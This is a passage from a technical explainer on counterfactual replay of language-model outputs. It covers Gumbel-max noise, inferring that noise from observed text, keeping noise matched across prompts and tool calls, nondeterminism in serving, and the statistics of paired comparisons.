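3. Subtract the logits to get the noise: u_v = y_v − ℓ_v for every token, including w.

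The evaluator does this at every position in the text, then runs the other condition with the resulting noise. It can handle the positions separately because the text fixes the logits at each one and the noise is independent across positions.

For step 2, *TACC* (2026), which concerns counterfactuals for outcomes that fall into categories, gives an explicit formula. Draw V uniformly between 0 and 1 and set

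y_v = ℓ_v − ln(e^(ℓ_v − y_w) − ln V).

The race between tokens shows why these steps are correct. With log-probabilities as the logits, a token's total score is minus the logarithm of its arrival time, so the first token to arrive has the highest score. The density for token i winning at time t is p_i e^(−t). The factor e^(−t) is the same for every token, so the winning time is independent of which token wins. Step 1 can therefore draw the winning time T without regard to the winner.

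The other tokens had not arrived by time T. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so the wait for each of these tokens restarts at T, and token j arrives at T plus a fresh exponential number divided by p_j. Taking minus the logarithm of that time gives the formula above.

Ravfogel and colleagues reach the same result by factoring the joint density of the winner w and all the scores into the probability that w wins, the density of the top score, and a truncated Gumbel density for each of the other tokens. Dividing by the probability that w wins leaves the distributions in steps 1 and 2.

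### An example with three ratings

Take the ratings from before, with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under condition A and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) under condition B. Suppose the surviving text shows that the model answered 2 under A. The probabilities sum to one, so the first step draws the winner's score from a standard Gumbel distribution. One draw might go as follows, with V the uniform random number behind each score:

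| Rating | V | Score under A (y) | Noise (y − ln p) | Score under B (noise + ln q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.662 | 0.032 | −1.578 |
| 2 (observed) | 0.40 | **0.087** | 1.291 | **0.087** |
| 3 | 0.50 | −1.478 | 0.132 | −0.561 |

Rating 2 has the highest score under A, as it must, and also under B. But another draw that is consistent with the observed 2 gives a different answer under B. If V for rating 3 had been 0.90 instead of 0.50, its noise would have been 1.243 and its score under B 0.550, so the model would have answered 3.

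Over many draws, the answer stays 2 in 77% of replays and becomes 3 in 23%, the same shares as in the earlier table of Gumbel-max pairs.

Saved noise would have removed this uncertainty. In the earlier Gumbel-max example, the model answered 1 under A and 3 under B. An evaluator with the saved state would get 3 in every replay under B. An evaluator who knew only that the answer under A was 1 would get 1 in 40% of replays, 2 in 14% and 3 in 46%.

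A single draw of inferred noise therefore gives one possible counterpart of the episode and shouldn't be called "the" counterfactual. The evaluator should draw the noise many times and report how often each outcome occurs. With 100 draws, a share of 77% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. For a longer answer, each draw covers all the positions and gives one complete output. The share of outputs that show the behaviour estimates how likely the behaviour was under B.

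One draw of inferred noise per episode is enough for conclusions about many episodes in aggregate. If an evaluator samples many answers under A and replays each once with inferred noise, the pairs follow the same joint distribution as pairs made with saved noise. Ravfogel and colleagues made this kind of aggregate comparison between 500 generated sentences and their counterparts from an altered model.

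### Where the text ends and which tokens were available

The noise at positions past the end of a finished text can't be inferred from that text. Ravfogel and colleagues draw fresh Gumbel numbers for those positions, so if a replay runs longer than the original, the extra tokens are sampled in the ordinary way.

Their procedure also draws fresh noise at the first position after the text, where the model chose the end token. This discards the information that the end token beat every other token, so the replay is more likely to run past the original ending. The evaluator can avoid this by treating the end token as one more observed token and applying the three steps to it. If a length limit cut the text off, there was no end token, and fresh noise is correct.

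Many samplers also exclude unlikely tokens before they draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Both routes can handle this by treating the exclusion as part of the network's computation. If the sampler excluded a token under A, the evaluator can't learn anything about that token's noise from the text and should draw it afresh. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), which applies the same inference to step-by-step decision problems, has a separate rule for drawing ordinary Gumbel numbers for unconstrained outcomes. Chatzi and colleagues warn that counterfactual stability is no longer guaranteed with top-k or top-p, because a token can enter or leave the set when the prompt changes.

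### Inference assumes the sampler

Hindsight sampling gives the noise that a Gumbel-max sampler would have needed to produce the text. It gives the same answer whether or not the original software used Gumbel-max. Suppose the rating of 2 came from inverse transform sampling with the order 1-2-3. With that sampler, every 2 under A becomes a 3 under B, so a replay with the original noise would always return 3, but hindsight sampling would give the 2 a 77% chance of staying a 2.

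Replaying condition A cannot show that the original sampler used Gumbel-max. The second step keeps every other token's score below the winner's, so the inferred noise always reproduces the original text under A. The replay can still catch a coding error.

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) distinguishes three ways of representing the sampler: as a Gumbel-max mechanism, as the actual pseudo-random generator on the machine, or as ideal chance with no underlying mechanism. A saved generator state fits the second description because it belongs to the program that ran. Under the third, the run contains no hidden noise to recover.

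The assumed process differs most from the real one when a human wrote the text. *Gumbel Machine* infers noise for student essays as if a language model had written them, then uses that noise to generate revised versions. The paper describes its results as counterfactuals under this substitute model, not as what the student would have written. It also notes that a model without training on student writing gives many of the students' words a low probability. An unlikely word needs a large noise value to be selected, so the noise inferred for such essays largely reflects how poorly the model predicts the student's writing.

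*Gumbel Machine* also simplifies the inference. To avoid summing over the whole vocabulary, it draws the winning token's noise from a standard Gumbel distribution restricted to values above the gap between the largest logit and the winning token's logit. This guarantees that the observed token wins, but the noise has the wrong distribution. With 100 equally likely tokens, the winner's median noise should be about 5.0, but the shortcut gives about 1.0. The winning token's lead is then too small, so the replay switches to another token too easily.

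The paper also scales the noise to control how closely the revision follows the essay, using a factor of 0.1 or 0.05 in its main experiments. With fresh noise, this would be the same as sampling at temperature 0.1 or 0.05, so the outputs no longer follow the model's ordinary probabilities. That may suit a writing tool, but an evaluator who wants to know how the model would have behaved should use the exact method without scaling.

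### When only part of the noise is on record

Evaluating an agent, a model that takes actions through software, can require both recording noise and inferring it within a single episode. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that configures a mobile network from a written request and then reports on the network's performance. The evaluator can save the noise behind the agent's tokens, but the network's own randomness, such as changes in traffic, can't be saved and has to be inferred.

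They therefore train a neural network to estimate which random inputs to a simulator are consistent with the observed performance. To replay, they give the agent the new request with its saved noise, run the resulting action through the simulator with the inferred inputs, and generate the new report, again with saved noise.

They used an emulator as the real network, so they could rerun it with the same random seed and compare their estimates with the true counterfactual. Over 100 test cases, the average error in throughput was 0.15 with inferred inputs and 0.28 with a fresh run of the emulator that ignored the original episode. Because one draw can still be wrong, they also describe a method that returns a set of reports. A separate calibration step chooses how many to generate so that, with high probability, at least one is close to the true counterfactual.

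### What access each route needs

Both routes need the full set of token probabilities under condition B, because a token that was unlikely under A may win the replay. They differ in what they need from the original episode:

| Route | Needed from the original episode | Needed for the replay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved noise | Generator states, or a seed and the rule that turns it into noise | Full logits under B and control of the sampler | One output |
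| Inferred noise | Exact prompt and tokens, sampler settings, and full logits under A | Full logits under B and control of the sampler | A distribution of outputs |
| Text only | Enough samples to estimate rates | Not possible in general | Average effect and bounds |

An evaluator who has the model's weights can compute any logits that either method needs. Saving the noise doesn't require the logits from the original run, but the evaluator has to start recording before the episode begins. Inferring the noise can be done years later if the evaluator still has the same version of the model, the complete prompt and the original settings. Hidden instructions added by a product would change the logits, and so would a different temperature.

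Open-source serving software already provides much of this. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* documentation describes a Gumbel-max sampler that computes its noise from a seed, and vLLM can also return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens. Modular's *gumbel_sampling_gpu* documents another Gumbel-max sampler with optional seeds. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a seed setting for individual requests.

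Fixing the seed does not remove small numerical differences in the logits. An older version of vLLM's *Reproducibility* guide guaranteed repeatable results only on the same hardware and software version, and not for online serving. SGLang has a mode that removes the variation caused by how the server groups requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this mode slows the model by 34% on average with two of SGLang's computing backends.

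Commercial interfaces are harder to use because the provider runs the sampler. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that hosted models are not deterministic in practice, even at zero temperature. It links to an OpenAI guide to a seed setting for reproducible outputs. Such a setting may make two runs share noise, but unless the provider publishes the sampling rule, the evaluator can't tell which coupling produced the pairs. Settings differ between providers and change over time, so an evaluator should check the model's current documentation.

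Some interfaces return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens. If the interface also lets the user continue a partial answer, the evaluator can do the sampling. For each token, the evaluator requests one step, ignores the provider's choice, applies Gumbel-max to the returned list, and sends back the text with the new token added. The evaluator can then replay outputs with saved noise, but the replayed system never picks a token outside the list, and every token needs a separate request.

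If an interface returns only text, an evaluator can still sample both conditions independently, estimate the average effect and compute the bounds on the share of flips. For one-token answers, the evaluator can also estimate the probabilities of ratings 1, 2 and 3 under each condition by repeated sampling, then use the Gumbel-max agreement formula to compute a full table of pairs for this example without any replay. Longer answers have far too many possible continuations to estimate this way. An evaluator could replace the hidden model with an open one, as in *Gumbel Machine*, but the replays would then show what the open model would have produced.

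## Keeping the noise matched when prompts and outputs differ

Saved or inferred noise pairs two runs only if each random number is used for the same purpose in both. Two runs can start from the same seed and still use the resulting numbers for different tokens. Even with correctly matched noise, the runs can diverge further once their texts differ. The outputs usually look normal in both cases, so an evaluator has to test for these problems.

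### Counting from the start of the output

Gumbel-max uses a fresh set of Gumbel numbers for every output token. The nth output token under prompt A should use the same set as the nth under prompt B, so the sampler has to count tokens from the start of the output. In the running example, prompt A contains the words "this is a test" and prompt B does not. If those words take up four tokens and the sampler counts from the start of the prompt, the first output token under A shares its noise with the fifth under B. Each run still follows the model's probabilities, so the rates are correct, but the pairs match no better than independent samples.

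Using the same seed for two fresh runs keeps their noise matched if the sampler counts steps from the first output token and draws the same number of random values at every step. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* shares noise between models this way. Gumbel-max always draws the same number of values. A sampler that draws candidates until it accepts one can use three values in one run and five in the other, after which the noise no longer matches for any later token.

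When the model resumes from an edited partial answer, the evaluator needs to match the position in the noise sequence as well as the seed. Suppose the model wrote "My favourite colour is blue" and then continued. The evaluator changes "blue", the fifth token, to "purple" and sends the edited sentence back as input. The next token should use the sixth set of noise, but a new request with the original seed starts again from the first. To prevent this, the evaluator can restore the random number generator state saved for the sixth token, or use a sampler that computes noise from the seed and an output position the evaluator specifies.

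An edit can also change the length of the text, but in the replay procedure of Chatzi and colleagues, this does not shift the noise for later tokens. In one example, they deleted the word "trusty" from the first sentence of a story about a sea captain and regenerated the rest. The new version matched the original until its last few words, where a captain "forever haunted by the what-ifs" became one "forever lost at sea". If the deletion had shifted the noise by one token, the story would probably have changed much earlier.

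Noise can also become mismatched when a server handles several requests at once and they share one random number generator, because the numbers each request gets then depend on what else is running. LMSYS reports that PyTorch's standard sampling function is not repeatable under batching. SGLang's replacement computes Gumbel noise with a seeded hash, which turns its inputs directly into random-looking numbers, so the result does not depend on earlier draws.

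### After the first differing token

Until the two outputs first differ, their contexts are the same except for the prompt. After that, the same noise acts on different text. Here is a pair in which B inserts one word:

| Output position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | I | am | happy | to | help | . |
| **B** | I | am | very | happy | to | help |

At position 4, "to" was chosen under A, perhaps partly because its Gumbel number was large. The same number favours "to" under B, but "to" is very unlikely after "I am very". The next word under B should be "happy", but its Gumbel number at position 4 is unrelated to its number at position 3. The two outputs have nearly the same meaning, but from this point their noise is misaligned by one word.

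After the first difference, shared noise therefore does less to keep the runs similar. That difference can come early even if the prompt has little effect on each token. If the two runs agree on each token with probability 0.99, half of all pairs differ within 69 tokens.

Some pairs of outputs match again after they differ, especially when the differing passages have the same number of tokens. In another version of the captain's story, Chatzi and colleagues changed "the endless sea" to "the endless blue". The next sentence began "she'd sailed" instead of "she had sailed", which probably replaced one token with another. The rest of that sentence and all of the next were identical. After that the stories differed again. In the original the captain loses everything, and in the replay she is reunited with a lost love.

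Shared noise may have no useful effect if the contexts become different enough. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* found essentially no correlation between the scores of very different models, even when they used the same noise. That experiment compared models, but the same problem should arise with two prompts that lead to very different next-token probabilities.

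### How close replays stay to the original

Chatzi and colleagues measured how much reusing noise keeps outputs similar. They took 2,000 questions from a collection of real chats and had two models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, answer them briefly. They then made two edited versions of each answer, replacing one random token in the first half for one version and one in the second half for the other. The model supplied the replacement, which had to differ from the original token.

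They regenerated the rest of the answer from each edit twice, once with fresh noise and once with the original noise. They compared both versions with the original ending by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, scaled for length. Each average covers 4,000 edited answers.

| Sampler | Setting varied | Models | Replay with original noise |
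|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | Temperature | Both | Closer to the original than with fresh noise |
| Gumbel-max with top-p | p, at temperature 0.6 | Both | Closer than with fresh noise |
| Gumbel-max with top-k | k, at temperature 0.6 | Both | Closer than with fresh noise |
| Inverse transform | Temperature | Llama only | Closer than with fresh noise, but less close than with Gumbel-max |

Llama's regenerated endings were closer to the originals than Ministral's, with either kind of noise. The weaker result for inverse transform sampling fits the rating example, in which the same noise could stop producing a 2 even though the probability of a 2 stayed the same.

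These results support reusing noise after a small edit, but a change of prompt may be harder. The edits tested left the question and the start of the answer unchanged, while a different prompt can alter the probabilities from the first token. Edit distance also counts each inserted word as only one step and does not measure whether the behaviour stayed the same. For example, adding "not" to an answer barely changes the edit distance but can reverse the meaning.

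### Why top-k and top-p can break stability

Under Gumbel-max, a token can replace another only if the change of prompt multiplied its probability by a larger factor. Top-k and top-p can break this rule because they remove tokens before the race begins. Suppose the sampler keeps the two most likely tokens:

| Token | Probability under A | Probability under B | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
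| maybe | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| no | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1.12 |

With all three tokens available, a "yes" under A would always stay a "yes" under B, because "yes" has the largest factor. Top-2 sampling can change this, because it leaves only "yes" and "maybe" under A, and only "yes" and "no" under B. If the Gumbel numbers are 0.2 for "yes", −0.5 for "maybe" and 1.0 for "no", then "yes" wins under A with a sum of −0.716, against −1.550 for "maybe". "No" would have won with −0.386 if the sampler hadn't excluded it. Under B, "no" is available and wins with −0.273, against −0.493 for "yes".

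This happens to 23% of the "yes" answers, although B raised the probability of "yes" by a larger factor than that of "no". The switch violates stability relative to the probabilities that the network computed. It is consistent with the truncated probabilities, because after truncation the probability of "no" rises from zero to 0.36. An evaluator who wants to rely on stability for individual tokens can turn truncation off, but the model under study then differs from one that normally uses it.

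### Same token, opposite behaviour

Shared noise makes tokens match, but matching tokens can have opposite meanings. Suppose a user asks the model to do something, and the prompt starts the answer with "I will" under A and "Why" under B. The model continues with "not" or "gladly" under A and with "not?" or "bother?" under B, each with probability 0.5. The question mark is a separate token. "I will not" and "Why bother?" are refusals, while "I will gladly" and "Why not?" are agreements. The model refuses half the time under each condition, so the average effect on refusal is zero.

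With inverse transform sampling and "not" first in the token order, A and B behave differently in every pair. A random number below 0.5 selects "not" under both conditions, giving "I will not" and "Why not?", so A refuses and B agrees. A number above 0.5 gives "I will gladly" and "Why bother?", so A agrees and B refuses.

With Gumbel-max, three Gumbel numbers matter, one each for "not", "gladly" and "bother". If the number for "not" is the largest, both runs pick "not", and if it is the smallest, neither does. The behaviours differ in both cases. They match only when the number for "not" is in the middle, which happens a third of the time:

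| Way of drawing the noise | Pairs in which the behaviour differs |
|---|---|
| Independent | 50% |
| Gumbel-max | 67% |
| Inverse transform, "not" first | 100% |

An evaluator who took the last row at face value would conclude that changing the prompt reverses every decision. The negative correlation also makes the estimated average effect less precise than it would be with independent sampling. If the model had written the openings itself, "not" would have been the third token under A and the second under B, so the two choices would have used separate noise and the behaviour would have differed in 50% of pairs.

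Numbered options create the same problem. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* gives the example of a text game in which a player meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. In another scene, the player meets a lion and option 2 is to face it. Replaying the first choice at the token level makes option 2 more likely in the second scene, so a player who cautiously hid from the bear becomes more likely to recklessly face the lion.

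The paper also tested this on Reddit comments by replacing the last token of each prompt and comparing the emotion of the continuation with that of the original. With token-level noise inferred from the text, the most probable emotion changed in 32% of cases for GPT2-XL and 37% for Llama-3.2-1B. A method that conditions on the emotion instead of the tokens reduced these figures to 2% and 5%, but it is designed to preserve the emotion, so its low figures do not show what the model would have done. The more useful result is that, with the token-level method, knowing the original emotion and replaying its noise did not make that emotion more likely than in an ordinary sample in about a third of cases.

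If both conditions have the same options, the evaluator can avoid this problem by listing them in the same order. If the orders must differ, the evaluator can attach each Gumbel number to an option's content instead of its label. When a scene adds an option, that option needs a fresh Gumbel number. In its token-level comparison, *Abstract Counterfactuals* gave such options a fixed value of zero, which does not preserve the model's probabilities.

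### Tool calls, longer conversations and outside randomness

Differences between runs can grow faster when the model acts through software. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe an agent as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model generates tokens one at a time. In the outer loop, software turns the finished output into an action, carries it out and adds the result to the context for the next model call. Their example is a customer-support agent that may look up an order (probability 0.64), escalate the case (0.20), ask a question (0.14) or deny the request (0.02). A different token at this point leads to a different action, and the result of that action changes the context for everything that follows.

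A single count of output tokens does not keep episodes with several model calls matched. If the first reply has 40 tokens under A and 55 under B, the second reply starts with the 41st set of noise under A and the 56th under B. The evaluator can instead restart the count at every model call and compute the noise from the episode's seed, the call number and the token's position in the call. But if the model makes an extra tool call under B, its third model call there may do the same job as its second under A. Where calls have recognisable purposes, such as planning or writing the final answer, the evaluator can keep them matched by using a separate stream of noise for each purpose.

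Simulation researchers call this synchronisation, meaning that each random number should serve the same purpose in both runs. Suppose they compare two queue designs and use one stream of numbers for both arrival and service times. If a customer leaves unserved under the second design, the number for that customer's service goes to the next event instead, and every later number is shifted too. The usual solution is to give arrivals and services separate streams and to draw a service time for every customer, including those who leave. *Deterministic random generation*, the documentation of the numerical software library masspcf, describes a related method for parallel computing. The library derives a separate generator for each element from one master seed, so the order in which the processor reaches the elements does not affect their random numbers.

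Sampling is only one source of variation in an agent. Hydari and Iqbal list others and ways to control them:

| Source of variation | Examples | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | Choice of the next word or tool | Same noise at the same position |
| Context | Retrieved documents, memory, available tools | Save the context and reuse it |
| Control software | Retries, time limits, safety filters | Fix the software version, rules and timing |
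| Tools and environment | Databases, web pages, the clock, users | Snapshots, recorded results or simulated tools |

When comparing prompts, these controls should not remove differences that the prompt itself causes. If prompt B leads the agent to search for something else, the search results should differ. Recorded results work only while both agents take the same actions, because a call that only B's agent makes has no recorded result. A snapshot of the database or a simulated tool can still return one, and any randomness inside the tool should have its own seed. If another language model plays the user, it also needs its own stream of noise.

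If the evaluator cannot control the environment, differences within pairs include the environment's effects. For example, a database that changes between the two runs can produce a flip even if the prompts have no effect.

### Small numerical differences

Matched noise also requires the network to compute the same probabilities each time. In practice, servers can introduce small differences because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 still gives 1,230. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240.

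Thinking Machines Lab traces most of the variation on servers to batching. A server groups requests from different users, and the group's size affects the order in which its processors add numbers. The same group of requests produces the same results every time, but a user cannot control who else is using the server. Repeating a request can therefore give slightly different probabilities, even with the same seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose the most likely token.

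With sampling, such an error changes the output when the winning token's lead is small enough. In the rating example under A, the winner leads the runner-up by less than 0.001 in about 0.06% of draws. If every token in a 1,000-token answer had those probabilities, 46% of answers would contain at least one lead that small. A single changed token can then change the rest of the answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore examines changes in the token probabilities and notes that these changes may matter at temperatures above zero.

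Karvonen and colleagues measured the effect with shared Gumbel noise. They recomputed each token from the original text before it, and more than 98% of tokens matched. With this procedure, one mismatch does not affect later tokens, whereas an ordinary rerun continues from any mismatch. Fewer complete outputs would match, because every token in them has to match. If each token matched independently with probability 0.98, about 13% of 100-token outputs would be identical.

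Special software can remove the effect of batching. LMSYS ran several tests with varying batches, with 50 trials each. In normal mode, most tests produced between two and eight different outputs, and one produced 18. In SGLang's deterministic mode, every test produced only one. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs with its own version, which was about 61.5% slower than normal. It also describes LLM-42, which checks outputs and redoes those that fail, so that most of the overhead falls on requests that need repeatable results.

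The two runs should also use the same hardware. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a developer's test in which all logits and tokens matched exactly across 10,000 runs on two servers with the same type of graphics processor. Between two types of processor, the logits differed by about 0.0000001, which would rarely change a token. Other systems vary more. Karvonen and colleagues found that ordinary differences between two processor types made it harder to detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 in one model. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tests 12 runtime configurations and notes that users often cannot choose the hardware. An evaluator who uses a hosted model may therefore have to measure this variation because they cannot remove it.

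### Running A against A

The basic test is to run condition A twice with the same noise and check that the outputs are identical. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the same context gives the same probabilities, and the same probabilities and noise give the same token. Adding that token to both texts keeps the contexts equal, so the same reasoning applies at the next step. If the outputs differ, the noise, the probabilities or something outside the model changed.

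The evaluator should run this test under the conditions of the real experiment, including normal server load, because a test on an idle server can miss the effects of batching. The evaluator should then repeat the test for B.

The test can also pass when the pairing is wrong. If the sampler counts from the start of the prompt, two runs of A still match because their prompts have the same length. The mismatch appears only when A runs against B. The two runs will also match at zero temperature, or if the server simply returns a stored answer. Some further tests cover these cases:

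| Test | Expected result | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A against A, same noise | Identical outputs | Ignored seed, shared generator, batching or a changed environment |
| A against A, different seeds | Different outputs in many pairs | Fixed seed, stored answers or zero temperature |
| A resumed from its own unedited partial answer | The original ending | Noise that restarts from the first position |
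| A against B, first token only | Agreement at the rate the coupling predicts | Noise that counts from the start of the prompt |

The second test matters because SGLang defaults to a sampling seed of 42 in deterministic mode. An evaluator who never changes the seed could collect 100 copies of one episode and mistake them for independent episodes. SGLang also applies a request's seed when deterministic mode is off, so the noise can match while the probabilities vary.

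For the first-token test, the evaluator computes the next-token probabilities under both prompts and applies the Gumbel-max agreement formula. In the rating example, matched noise should give the same rating in 63% of pairs, compared with 29% for independent noise. With 400 pairs, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

If some A-against-A pairs still differ after the evaluator has controlled everything possible, the share in which the scored behaviour differs is a baseline. Suppose the behaviour differs in 4% of A-against-A pairs and 12% of A-against-B pairs. Some of the 12% may come from numerical errors or a changing environment, and the evaluator can't tell which from the outputs alone. Running each pair several times with the same noise helps to identify the unstable pairs. A difference that appears in every run is more likely to come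 from the change of prompt, under the chosen coupling, than one that appears in only some runs.

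## Estimating an average effect with shared or independent noise

Sharing the noise does not change the average effect. It usually reduces the random error in the estimate of that effect, but can also increase it.

### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

Return to the behaviour that occurs in 30% of episodes under A and 20% under B. Suppose the evaluator draws 1,000 sets of noise values, runs both conditions on each set, and gets these counts:

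| | Behaviour under B | No behaviour under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour under A** | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| **No behaviour under A** | 50 | 650 | 700 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

An episode scores 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not, and D is a pair's score under A minus its score under B. D equals 1 for 150 pairs, −1 for 50 pairs and 0 for the remaining 800, so its average is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. An evaluator who samples the conditions independently subtracts the 20% rate under B from the 30% rate under A and gets the same estimate.

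The two designs differ in variance. D² equals 1 in the 200 pairs that differ, so its average is 0.20, and

Var(D) = 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19.

With independent noise, the variances of the two scores add up. A yes-or-no score with rate p has variance p(1 − p), which gives

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.37.

The variance of an average over n pairs is the variance of one pair divided by n. For the same precision, shared noise therefore requires about 51% (0.19/0.37) as many pairs as independent noise.

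For any yes-or-no score, the variance of D is the share of pairs that differ minus the square of the average effect. The average effect is the same under every coupling, so the estimate is always more precise when fewer pairs differ. With rates of 30% and 20%, the variance can be as low as 0.09, when only 10% of pairs differ, or as high as 0.49, when half of them do. At the upper end, matching the precision of independent noise would take 32% more pairs with shared noise. For ratings, the variance also depends on the size of each change, which is why the coupling with the least agreement had the lowest variance in the earlier rating example.

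### Where the gain comes from

Write X for the score under A and Y for the score under B. Then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

The covariance is the average of the product XY minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when the scores tend to be high together and low together. In 15% of the pairs in the worked example, XY is 1, and it is 0 in the rest, so the covariance is 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. Twice that is 0.18, the gap between 0.37 and 0.19.

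*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* shows that the gain depends on the correlation ρ between the two scores. If the scores have equal variances, pairing with shared noise requires 1 − ρ times as many pairs as independent noise for the same precision. In the paper's economic simulation, ρ ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. With 44 runs, the estimated effect of a basic income on wealth inequality had a 95% interval from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, and from −0.097 to 0.018 without it. In the worked example ρ is 0.49, so the gain is much smaller.

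Most evaluations use many tasks. A task here is a question or request that the evaluator writes in two versions, one for each condition. If both designs use the same tasks, the scores have some covariance even with independent noise, because a task that often triggers the behaviour under A tends to trigger it under B too. The total covariance has two parts:

Cov(X, Y) = average of the covariance within each task + covariance of the two rates across tasks.

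Sharing the noise affects only the covariance within tasks. The covariance across tasks is present in both designs and cancels when we compare them, so

variance with independent noise − variance with shared noise = 2 × average within-task covariance.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, by Corvelo Benz and colleagues, states a similar result for two models answering the same prompts. Its Proposition 1 gives the gain as twice the covariance of the two models' scores, with both the noise and the prompt random. Read literally, this includes the covariance across prompts and overstates the gain. If both models always solve one prompt and always fail another, their scores have a covariance of 0.25, so the formula implies that the difference in scores has a variance of 0.5 with independent noise. The true variance is zero, because the two scores never differ.

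The error comes from a step in the proof that replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, which is valid for a single prompt but not for an average over several. The paper's main conclusions still hold, because the proof of Proposition 2 and the experiment plots use the covariance within each prompt. But an evaluator who computes one correlation across all tasks could expect a large benefit from shared noise where there is none.

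The within-task covariance can also be negative when an evaluator compares two fixed prompts, as the "not" example showed. *Cord* proves that shared noise never increases the variance in a different setting, where the two options being compared are independent draws from the same distribution. Their covariance is then the variance of a single quantity, which cannot be negative.

### Standard errors and a paired test

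The standard error is the square root of the variance of D divided by the number of pairs. For the 1,000 pairs it is √(0.19/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 7.3 to 12.7 points. Independent noise would give a standard error of 1.9 points and an interval from 6.2 to 13.8.

The evaluator should compute the standard error from the differences within pairs. If the noise is mismatched, this standard error is close to the one for independent samples. Applying the formula for independent samples to shared-noise pairs gives a confidence interval that is too wide when the covariance is positive and too narrow when it is negative.

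McNemar's test suits yes-or-no scores from a single task. It ignores the pairs that agree. If the average effect were zero, a pair that differs would be equally likely to show the behaviour under A only or under B only, so the test compares the counts of 150 and 50 with 200 tosses of a fair coin:

z = (150 − 50)/√(150 + 50) = 7.1.

With only a few differing pairs, the evaluator should use exact binomial probabilities. If there were 100 pairs in the same proportions, 15 would be "A only" and 5 "B only", giving an exact two-sided p-value of 0.04. An ordinary test comparing 30% with 20% in two independent samples of 100 gives a p-value of about 0.10. For ratings, the evaluator can use a paired t-test on the differences instead.

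A large p-value is compatible with many flips, because a change of prompt may add the behaviour as often as it removes it.

### Several tasks with repeated draws

With several tasks, the evaluator averages the differences within each task, then averages those means across tasks. The right standard error depends on whether the conclusion is about only these tasks or about a wider population of similar tasks.

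For a fixed set of tasks, only the sampling noise matters. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, combine the variances task by task:

V = Σ w_i² s_i²/n_i,

where w_i is the weight of task i, s_i² is the variance of the differences within it, and n_i is its number of pairs. The standard error is the square root of V, and each task needs at least two pairs.

To generalise to other tasks, the evaluator treats each task's average difference as one observation, and divides the variance of these averages by the number of tasks. This includes the noise and also the variation in the effect from task to task. With K tasks and n pairs per task, the expected result is

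V = (τ² + σ²/n)/K,

where τ² is the variance of the true effects across tasks and σ² is the average noise variance of a pair. Shared noise reduces σ² and leaves τ² as it was. Suppose there are 100 tasks, τ² is 0.02, and σ² is 0.37 with independent noise and 0.19 with shared noise:

| Pairs per task | Standard error, independent noise | Standard error, shared noise | Saving in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
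| 1 | 6.2 points | 4.6 points | 46% |
| 10 | 2.4 points | 2.0 points | 32% |
| 100 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 8% |

Running each task many times averages out most of the noise, so sharing noise removes little more. Treating 10 pairs on each of 100 tasks as 1,000 independent observations understates the standard error, giving 1.4 points instead of 2.0 in this example. McNemar's test also requires independent pairs, which the pooled pairs are not, so a t-test on the 100 task averages is safer.

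Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the same two sources of variance across more than 100,000 pairs of models. He uses "paired" to mean that both models answer the same questions, not that they share noise. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, this pairing lowers the typical standard error of a difference from 6 points to 4, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to 1 or 2. Wang finds that sampling answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Shared noise helps most when sampling noise is larger, but so does sampling more answers per question, which works with any model interface. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2026) also finds that several answers per prompt make benchmark estimates more accurate.

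The two conditions should share noise within each task, but the noise should be independent across tasks. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested what happens when a model answers a set of multiple-choice questions with one seed. A draw that favours the letter "B" then favours it in every question, so questions with the same correct letter tend to be right or wrong together. Ali detected no such pattern in any of the 12 runs with separate seeds. An evaluator can avoid the problem by computing each seed from the task's identifier and the draw number. If existing data used one seed per pass for all tasks, the evaluator can average the differences within each pass and compute the noise part of the standard error from the variation between these averages.

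### What experiments on models have found

Corvelo Benz and colleagues presented the main study of these savings at the AISTATS conference in 2026. They compared models rather than prompts, and their proofs cover two simple cases.

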